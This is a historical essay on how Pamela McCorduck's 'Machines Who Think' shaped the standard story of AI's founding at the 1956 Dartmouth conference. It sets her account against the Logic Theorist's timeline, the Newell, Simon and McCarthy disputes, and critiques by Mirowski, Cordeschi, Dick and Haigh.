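The Logic Theorist was not quite working when Newell and Simon presented it at Dartmouth. In his autobiography, Simon dates JOHNNIAC's first complete proof, of theorem 2.01, to 9 August 1956. *AI Turns Fifty* (Cordeschi 2007) also puts the first machine proof in August. The summer project began around 18 June, and Newell and Simon stayed for about a week by Simon's estimate and a few days by McCarthy's. If they came when McCarthy expected them, they left more than a month before the first proof. Simon claims only that they handed out a description of the program and showed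 "early debugging outputs". The description was probably *The Logic Theory Machine* (Newell and Simon 1956), a RAND paper that first appeared on 15 June. The people in Hanover therefore saw a full design, proofs done by hand and some early output from the computer. This was much more than most of the other participants had, but McCorduck's word "working" overstates it.

The error has persisted. Shrager opened his March 2026 paper by saying the two men brought "a system that actually ran", but explained on the next page that it wasn't yet running on a machine. He and Moews corrected the opening in their November paper.

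The word "only" also leaves out Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program had run on the first model of the IBM 701, according to his own 1983 draft. Cordeschi dates this to 1952 and says a version that learned was completed in 1954. McCarthy wrote in 1987 that the only people with results from computer programs were Newell, Simon and Shaw's team, and Samuel, while he and Minsky "had theories". Samuel was well ahead in terms of what had run on a computer by June 1956.

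Shrager says in his March paper that Samuel wanted a good checkers player, while Newell and Simon wanted to model human thought in general. McCorduck can be defended on these grounds, and they are a fair reason for finding the Logic Theorist more important, but Samuel's program also worked. Samuel's was not the only earlier program that learned. In Cambridge, England, Anthony Oettinger had written one that went from shop to shop in a simulated town and remembered where it had found things.

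McCorduck probably took the claim from Simon. He wrote in his autobiography that the Logic Theorist was the only programmed example of artificial intelligence presented at Dartmouth, and he left Samuel off his list of participants. This may be an honest mistake, since Ray Solomonoff's notes place Samuel in Hanover on 7 August, and Newell and Simon may have missed him if they came in June. Simon did remember a rival, Trenchard More, who had brought his own scheme for proving theorems in logic. It used natural deduction, in which one reasons from temporary assumptions as well as axioms, and More too had tested his scheme only by hand.

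McCorduck writes that nobody "save Newell and Simon themselves" sensed the long-range significance of their work (2004 edition, p. 124). The evidence for this indifference comes mainly from the two men themselves. Simon told her in 1975 that he had thought the work more earth-shaking than most people did, and was surprised by how few realised they were living in a different world. He immediately added that this was an egocentric view, the inventor's own evaluation.

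McCarthy remembered the visit very differently. In his 2006 essay he calls Newell and Simon "the stars of the show", and he eventually built Lisp on their idea of list structures. But his memory isn't perfect either. He writes that they compared the program's output with records of students solving the same kind of problem. By Simon's account, a graduate student only began taping such sessions in the autumn of 1956, so McCarthy may have been remembering a later talk. Perhaps both men were right about the mood, since McCarthy was enthusiastic about how the program stored its formulas, while Simon had wanted people to be enthusiastic about what it meant for the human mind.

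### The walk with Rosenblith

The disagreement became open in September 1956, when the Institute of Radio Engineers (IRE) met at MIT and set aside a session for the summer's results. McCarthy expected to report on all of them, including the Logic Theorist. Newell and Simon objected strongly. McCorduck writes in her memoir that Walter Rosenblith, the session's chair, walked the two of them around the campus for an hour or more just before the meeting. They agreed that McCarthy would speak about the summer in general and that Newell would then present his and Simon's work.

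(She calls the host the IEEE, which did not yet exist. The IRE later became part of it.)

Simon tells the same story in his autobiography, with small differences. He says that "someone" proposed that McCarthy give the summary, and that he and Newell "dissented loudly" because their work was the only programmed example and had begun before the conference. McCorduck gives Simon as her source for the negotiation, so the two accounts are not independent. McCarthy's only comment on the meeting in his 1987 note is that it drew engineers' attention to the field, and he also leaves the quarrel out of his 2006 essay.

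Less seems to have been at stake than the story implies. The IRE's journal published a full paper on the Logic Theorist that same September, under Newell's and Simon's names. A printed paper has to be ready well before a meeting, so they can hardly have won the right to publish it on a walk that morning. They were probably arguing about who would speak, and whether the audience would take their program for a product of McCarthy's summer conference.

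Newell and Simon were right on that question. They had designed the Logic Theorist before they went to Hanover, and JOHNNIAC had produced a proof by September, so McCorduck's description of it as a working program was true by then. McCarthy later conceded the substance of their claim. He admitted that he and Minsky had only theories, and in 1987 he wrote that Newell and Simon had begun the first continuous work on AI with computers in 1954, and that Newell deserved to be called the first computer-based AI professional.

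Shaw had more reason to feel aggrieved than any of them. Simon did most of the pencil-and-paper work on the proof strategy, while Newell and Shaw did most of the programming language. Newell told McCorduck that Shaw was a real computer scientist in a sense that neither he nor Simon was. Yet the Christmas announcement omits Shaw, and McCorduck does not count him among her four founding fathers. Newell and Simon won the 1975 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, without him. Simon writes that this embarrassed them, and that they insisted that the citation acknowledge Shaw's part in inventing list processing.

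### Complex information processing

Newell and Simon also disliked the name of the field. Simon told McCorduck that they had gone through a long list of terms for their work and "settled on complex information processing". In her memoir she writes that the term sacrificed all poetry for dreary precision, and that it did not catch on.

The RAND papers support Simon. He and Newell used the phrase "complex information processing" in the title of a report of 1 May 1956 and again in the subtitle of the June paper on the Logic Theorist. They had therefore chosen it before they arrived in Hanover, although McCarthy's term, "artificial intelligence", was by then about nine months old. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind*, a history of the field's origins, describes the Dartmouth meeting as the moment when Newell and Simon's term was rejected, which suggests a decision, but they went on using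 it. Their group at Carnegie was still numbering its "C.I.P." working papers in June 1958, and McCarthy recalled that they kept to the term for some years. He was more critical of the other holdouts, remarking that the organisations that resisted his term longest hadn't contributed much to the subject.

The choice of name reflected a difference over what the work was for. Minsky told McCorduck in an October 1974 interview that Newell and Simon had always pretended to be interested in how humans work. He said that he and his colleagues had pretended not to care much about that, because it wouldn't help much towards a general theory of intelligence.

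This is a joke at everyone's expense, including his own, and the half about Newell and Simon is unfair. In January 1956 Simon was already telling de Groot that the program's processes "would look very human to you". The National Academy of Sciences (2024), in its memoir of Newell, describes understanding the human mind as his steady aim from the autumn of 1955. Their response to a poor test result is more telling. Simon's group recorded people thinking aloud as they solved logic problems, and the first transcripts, in the spring of 1957, showed that the Logic Theorist fit human behaviour poorly. If Newell and Simon had only been pretending, they could have ignored the tapes and gone on proving theorems. Instead they studied what their subjects did and used it to design their next program, the General Problem Solver.

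## How the account became standard and how historians have challenged it, 1979 to 2026

*Machines Who Think* had little competition when it came out. Newell (1983), one of its main characters, wrote in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* that he expected real histories of the field eventually, but that the time for them had "certainly not come". Until then, readers would mostly have to rely on what scientists say in prefaces, citations and acknowledgements. He knew of only a few works that went further, including McCorduck's, and thought even these had "no deliberate historiographic pretensions". This seems fair. McCorduck's subtitle called the book a personal inquiry, and Newell warned readers of his own essay that he was a partisan in some of the history he told.

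Simon was warmer about the book. A few months before he died in February 2001, he emailed McCorduck to urge her to get it back into print because, he wrote, more machines were thinking every day and each would want a copy. The Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln prints a blurb in which he calls it "the most reliable source on the first couple of decades". The blurb is dated March 2004, three years after his death, so he must have made the remark earlier, perhaps in the same correspondence. Simon knew those decades well, but he also had reason to like a book whose contents page describes the discoveries of Newell, Shaw and Simon as so influential that people take them for granted.

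McCarthy once remarked that the existing histories weren't very good. Eight years after McCorduck's book came out, he wrote in *The Dartmouth Conference* that it would take a historian to properly answer how important the summer had been. McCarthy (1989), in *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield*, complained that J. Schopman, a contributor to that book, had explained the summer project without interviewing the participants or looking for documents. His model of a good historian was Herbert Stoyan, who wrote from East Germany to everyone involved in the early work on Lisp, collected their papers, and later compared what people told him with what the papers said. For Dartmouth, McCarthy recommended reading the proposal and asking the Rockefeller Foundation whether anyone there had written a memorandum justifying the grant.

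The review doesn't mention McCorduck, but her account met about half of its standard. She interviewed the participants and quoted the proposal, but she didn't tell the foundation's side, which Grace Solomonoff later told from the foundation's file.

### What spread because of the book

The historian of economics Philip Mirowski, the most thorough critic of *Machines Who Think*, wrote that it had forged "the template for most subsequent histories". He reported that by 2003 it was the first source on the history page of AI Topics, a website about AI, and that its story line was popular in textbooks. Wikipedia's long article on the history of AI cites the 2004 edition at many points. The podcast Artificial Intelligence and You compares McCorduck to Boswell and calls her the scribe of the entire field.

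But much of the Dartmouth story would have spread without McCorduck. The four men at the centre of a retelling are a clue to its source. Her founders are McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon. The plaque that Dartmouth put up in 2006 instead names McCarthy, Minsky, Rochester and Shannon and quotes the conjecture from their proposal, so its writer probably worked from the proposal rather than her book. The plaque places Minsky at MIT, although he was still at Harvard in 1956. It also says the term "artificial intelligence" was first used that summer, although the four men had used it in the title of their proposal a year earlier.

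The computing profession had honored the four men McCorduck treated as AI's founders before she published her account, so they did not need it to become famous. In "Conjoined Twins" (*Communications of the ACM*, 2023), the historian Thomas Haigh points out that all four were among the eleven men who received the Turing Award in its first decade. Newell and Simon received theirs in 1975, while McCorduck was still doing her interviews.

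McCarthy thought the conference's direct scientific results were meagre, but he credited it with naming the subject and drawing engineers' attention to it. He recalled that when he and Minsky told Jerome Wiesner of MIT in the spring of 1958 that they wanted to start an AI laboratory, Wiesner responded with enthusiasm "rather than a blank stare". This is better evidence of the conference's influence than McCorduck's "everyone was there", because it describes something that happened afterwards. But it relies on one man's memory, and Wiesner might have been enthusiastic without the conference.

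The long prehistory, from Homer to the computer, is much more clearly McCorduck's contribution. She also did much to spread the claim that Newell and Simon brought the only working program, and Moews and Shrager still cited her for it in 2026.

Some popular versions are cruder than McCorduck's. An article from the University of Sydney (2024) likens the summer to a "mythical Big Bang of AI" and traces everything known about neural networks back to it. McCorduck has a chapter before Dartmouth on earlier attempts to link brains and machines, including the work of McCulloch and Pitts. Mitchell, in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, writes that a group of prominent researchers "spent the summer" defining the field, but most of the participants came for only a few days or weeks. She cites the proposal, which shows only what the organisers hoped would happen.

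### The college celebrates

Dartmouth has held two large anniversary conferences. *AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs* (2006), a report in the student newspaper, *The Dartmouth*, describes the three-day fiftieth-anniversary conference, where only a few of the more than forty presentations were about the past. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) contributed $200,000, more than twenty-five times what the Rockefeller Foundation had given for the whole original summer.

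The seventieth anniversary brought a year of events and a conference in Hanover from 29 to 31 October 2026, which the Rockefeller Foundation helped fund. Dartmouth Engineering had announced it as "The Dartmouth Conference, Revisited", using the name McCorduck and McCarthy both gave the 1956 meeting. The 2026 conference was mainly about the present, and Dartmouth's *Short Takes From the AI at 70 Conference* (2026) begins with sessions on national security and teaching.

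Dartmouth tells the founding story confidently in its publicity. Its *"What Must Remain Human?" Conference* (2026) says that the summer project "launched the field" and that the term "artificial intelligence" was coined in Hanover. The second claim is doubtful, because McCarthy spent the summer of 1955 at IBM's laboratory in Poughkeepsie, New York, and may well have thought of the name there; the proposal is dated 31 August. Dartmouth's business school says that ten researchers gathered in July 1956 for eight weeks, but ten was only the number the organisers had planned for.

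In the alumni magazine, Hertog quotes the mathematician Dan Rockmore as saying "AI was born here at Dartmouth". She adds that people dismissed AI as a pipe dream when the workshop failed to deliver, and that funding dried up. But McCarthy and Minsky started their laboratory within two years of the workshop, large military grants followed in the 1960s, and funders became reluctant only in the early 1970s.

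The college archivists' *The birth of "A.I."* (Rauner Library, 2026) is more careful. It describes the summer as a series of talks and meetings, with different people present at different times. It also explains that the library has few documents about the event because the college did not formally sponsor or organise it. None of this depends on McCorduck, and the college would probably have believed that something important began on its campus without a historian's account.

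### Mirowski and operations research

Mirowski reviewed the book in *AI Magazine* in the winter of 2003, just before the new edition. He admired McCorduck's powers of observation and thought that no later history had been more successful. But he called hers an internalist history, one that explains a field by the ideas of its own members and leaves out money, institutions and rival fields. Unlike most of her readers, he could quote from the transcripts of her interviews.

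Mirowski argued that Simon's viewpoint dominated the book, and that McCorduck hadn't revealed how far her friendships in Pittsburgh had influenced it. She had admitted that the account was personal and impressionistic, but that doesn't tell readers whose opinions it contains. He saw Simon's influence in her choice of Dartmouth as the pivotal event, the central place she gave to programs that manipulate symbols, her disdain for philosophers, and her treatment of von Neumann as someone who believed that computers would never think.

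The charge is largely right, and a story in McCorduck's memoir supports it. When Columbia University dedicated a computer science building in 1983, the provost read out remarks that she had drafted for him. Simon leaned over and asked whether she knew whose ideas those were. She laughed, since they were obviously Simon's, recycled by her. (He corrected her: they were Alan Perlis's, Newell's and his own.)

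McCorduck's treatment of Dartmouth, though, is a poor example of Simon's influence. Simon was there for about a week and insisted that his program had come first. In 1997 he wrote, as quoted by Cordeschi, that AI "was born in the basement" of Carnegie's business school. If McCorduck had simply followed Simon, she would have put the turning point in Pittsburgh in December 1955.

Mirowski's main complaint was that McCorduck gave too little attention to operations research, the use of mathematics to improve military and business decisions, which grew out of the Second World War. He argued that by the mid-1950s its practitioners risked becoming providers of a specialised service, like accountants. Newell and Simon wanted to tackle the decisions that generals and chief executives make, which are too poorly defined for standard methods of finding the best answer. Programs that searched by rules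 of thumb seemed to offer a way. McCorduck mentions operations research only twice, in passing, and claims that AI "did not originate in the search for solutions to practical problems".

Shaw had told her otherwise in an interview on 16 June 1975. He said he had seen artificial intelligence as "a way of going beyond the limits of operations research" and of the well-specified problems that computers could then handle, not as the threat familiar from science fiction. She didn't follow up the remark in the interview and left it out of the book.

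Mirowski takes this as an explicit rejection of McCorduck's frame. That is a little too strong, because Shaw rejected the idea of AI as a threat, and McCorduck never claimed that the founders saw it as one. But his motive was plainly practical, and she should have printed what he said, since he was one of the three people who wrote the program at the centre of her story.

Shaw was looking back twenty years, but some evidence from the time supports him. Cordeschi describes a symposium in March 1956 at which speakers from government, industry and universities discussed what computers might do for planning and management. David Sayre of IBM, whom McCarthy and his colleagues had listed as a possible participant in their summer project, said that scheduling production or controlling air traffic would need machines that improved their own procedures. John Mauchly, who had helped build the early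 computer ENIAC, replied that many people were interested in "what has been given the name 'artificial intelligence'". Some people were therefore connecting the new name with the unsolved problems of operations research months before the Dartmouth conference.

The connection to operations research is much weaker for McCorduck's other two founders, McCarthy and Minsky. McCarthy came to the subject from mathematics. In his 1989 review, he reports that Minsky named Rashevsky, McCulloch and Pitts as influences, all of whom worked on mathematical models of the nervous system. Mirowski traces the appeal of the term "artificial intelligence" to operations research because he thinks it was usefully ambiguous about whether programs should imitate people or merely help them. But McCarthy chose the name, and the two men with the strongest ties to operations research disliked it.

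### RAND and the military

Mirowski suggested that the turning point came instead at RAND, with a 1950 group that called its subject "Applied Robotology" and the Systems Research Laboratory that grew out of it. Merrill Flood, a mathematician at RAND, explained in 1951 that the purpose was to make a mixed team discuss a problem, whether a hard one such as consciousness or a relatively easy one such as learning, only in terms of something they could design into an object. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote the Logic Theorist in this setting, where people expected ideas to end up as code. McCorduck emphasizes the program but says little about the institution that made it possible.

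Starting the history at RAND explains very well why Newell and Simon had more to show than the others in 1956. RAND also had a small part in the summer project itself, since McCarthy got the idea from hearing about a RAND summer study. But starting there doesn't explain the geometry machine, Lisp or the name of the field, which came from people at Dartmouth, Harvard and IBM. RAND is a better starting point than Dartmouth for one of the field's main traditions, but a worse one for the rest. The idea of a single turning point came from McCorduck, and it might be wiser to give it up.

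Mirowski's criticism about military money is stronger. He says that AI depended overwhelmingly on it from 1962 to 1975, and that its patrons justified the spending by its usefulness for command, communications and logistics. McCarthy had given essentially the same account in his review fourteen years earlier. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had argued around 1960 that the military was building large command systems without supporting the science behind them. DARPA, then called ARPA, offered to create an office and a budget if he would run it, and AI was one of the fields he funded. McCarthy thought progress would have been much slower if AI researchers had had to persuade committees of physicists and psychologists. Leaving out military funding therefore weakens McCorduck's account of how the field grew, but not her account of the summer conference, which a private foundation paid for.

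Some of Mirowski's other explanations are less convincing. He says that AI first found a home in business schools and departments of communication because operations research was already there. This fits Carnegie but not MIT or Stanford, where AI grew up alongside computer science. He also blames Britain's slow start on the unambitious, low-technology operations research practised there. McCarthy had a simpler explanation for Europe in general. He said that AI there got only what the established sciences left over, and that new PhDs couldn't start projects of their own.

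McCorduck used the review as publicity. Her web page for the 2004 edition quotes its opening, including the sentence about the template, and stops before the criticism begins. She could hardly have answered that criticism in the new edition, because *Nature* was already reviewing the book in February 2004. The edition kept the heading "The Turning Point" for the part that opens with Dartmouth. She could have responded in her memoir fifteen years later, but she told the story there with the same emphasis on Newell and Simon's working program.

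### Cybernetics and the meetings before Dartmouth

McCorduck gives cybernetics an important but temporary role. Her second chapter credits it with replacing energy with information as the model for thinking about minds. Her fourth describes failed attempts to equate the on-off logic of computers with that of neurons, and she then turns to Dartmouth. In *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, Kline (2011) used unpublished archives to study how the conference began and found that cybernetics, automata studies and AI were related in complex ways in the 1950s. This corrects the neat order of McCorduck's chapters, in which one approach fails and the next takes over.

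In his review, McCarthy gives a motive that his other accounts leave out. He invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought its focus on analogue feedback was misguided, and he wanted neither to accept its founder, Norbert Wiener, as a guru nor to have to argue with him. The separation from cybernetics was therefore partly about personalities, not only a judgment of results. It was also incomplete, since Ashby and McCulloch both visited Hanover that summer.

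Cordeschi shows that much of the discussion had already taken place. In March 1955, the Institute of Radio Engineers held a symposium on machines that simulate the human brain, with McCulloch, Oettinger and Rochester among the speakers and Minsky among the discussants. Rochester had used an IBM 701 to test the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that neurons that are repeatedly active together form lasting groups. When no groups formed, he tested a revision proposed by one of Hebb's students, using sixty-three simulated neurons, and got better results. Oettinger distinguished between building machines to help people with intellectual work and building them to understand the brain. The biologist Otto Schmitt wanted computers to reason with a "grey logic" that could handle incomplete and conflicting information.

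McCorduck claims that the Dartmouth conference brought together many separate projects. Cordeschi's evidence indicates that it was one of several meetings that did so, and not obviously the most productive, since the 1955 symposium at least left a published transcript. He doesn't challenge her account of the summer itself. He still treats Dartmouth as AI's official birth and doesn't propose another date.

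### The standard account

In 2019 the historian Stephanie Dick used the Dartmouth plaque to summarize what she called the standard account, and argued that such accounts overstate the importance of both the workshop and the symbolic approach. McCorduck's book did much to make Dartmouth famous, but it is also one of the best sources for doubting the workshop's importance. Dick's evidence on the workshop is McCarthy's complaint, which she quotes from the book, that everyone was stubborn and exchanged few ideas.

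Dick disagrees more deeply with McCorduck's idea of an ancient wish, although she doesn't address it by name. She points out that ideas of intelligence change. In the eighteenth century people admired rapid calculation as a sign of mathematical genius, but by the middle of the nineteenth they saw it as mechanical work, fit for low-paid clerks and eventually for machines. If so, Lull's reasoning device and the Logic Theorist weren't successive attempts at the same thing. McCorduck can still say that people have imagined artificial beings since Homer, but it is much harder to say that the founders finally did what Homer had imagined.

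Haigh makes a similar point about the years just before Dartmouth. In his popular 1949 book *Giant Brains*, Edmund Berkeley treated every computer as a thinking machine because it handled information and controlled the order of its own operations. The founders of AI counted only harder tasks as thought, such as learning, using language or proving theorems. Haigh calls this a retreat from a more radical idea. McCorduck presents the founders as the first to take thinking machines seriously as science, while Haigh presents them as raising the standard for what counted as a thinking machine.

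He describes AI as a brand that researchers at a few elite institutions used to win support and strengthen their position in the new field of computer science. AI took in older work, including research on neural networks, and its leaders later drew firmer boundaries. He cites a citation study showing that neural-network research was more prominent than symbolic research through the 1950s and into the early 1960s, and fell far behind only in the 1970s and 1980s. McCorduck interviewed her founders just as their approach was winning, so her emphasis on symbols reflects what leading researchers believed in 1975 much better than what people were working on in 1956.

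Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and calls the name a marketing term from the start. In her view, McCarthy and his colleagues needed a name that would cover their different projects, appeal to the foundation and set them apart from Wiener. McCarthy admitted to wanting distance from Wiener, and the proposal's four separate research plans make it very plausible that the group needed a name to cover them all. The name did not appeal especially well to the foundation. Morison still found the subject hard to grasp and gave them little more than half of what they had asked for.
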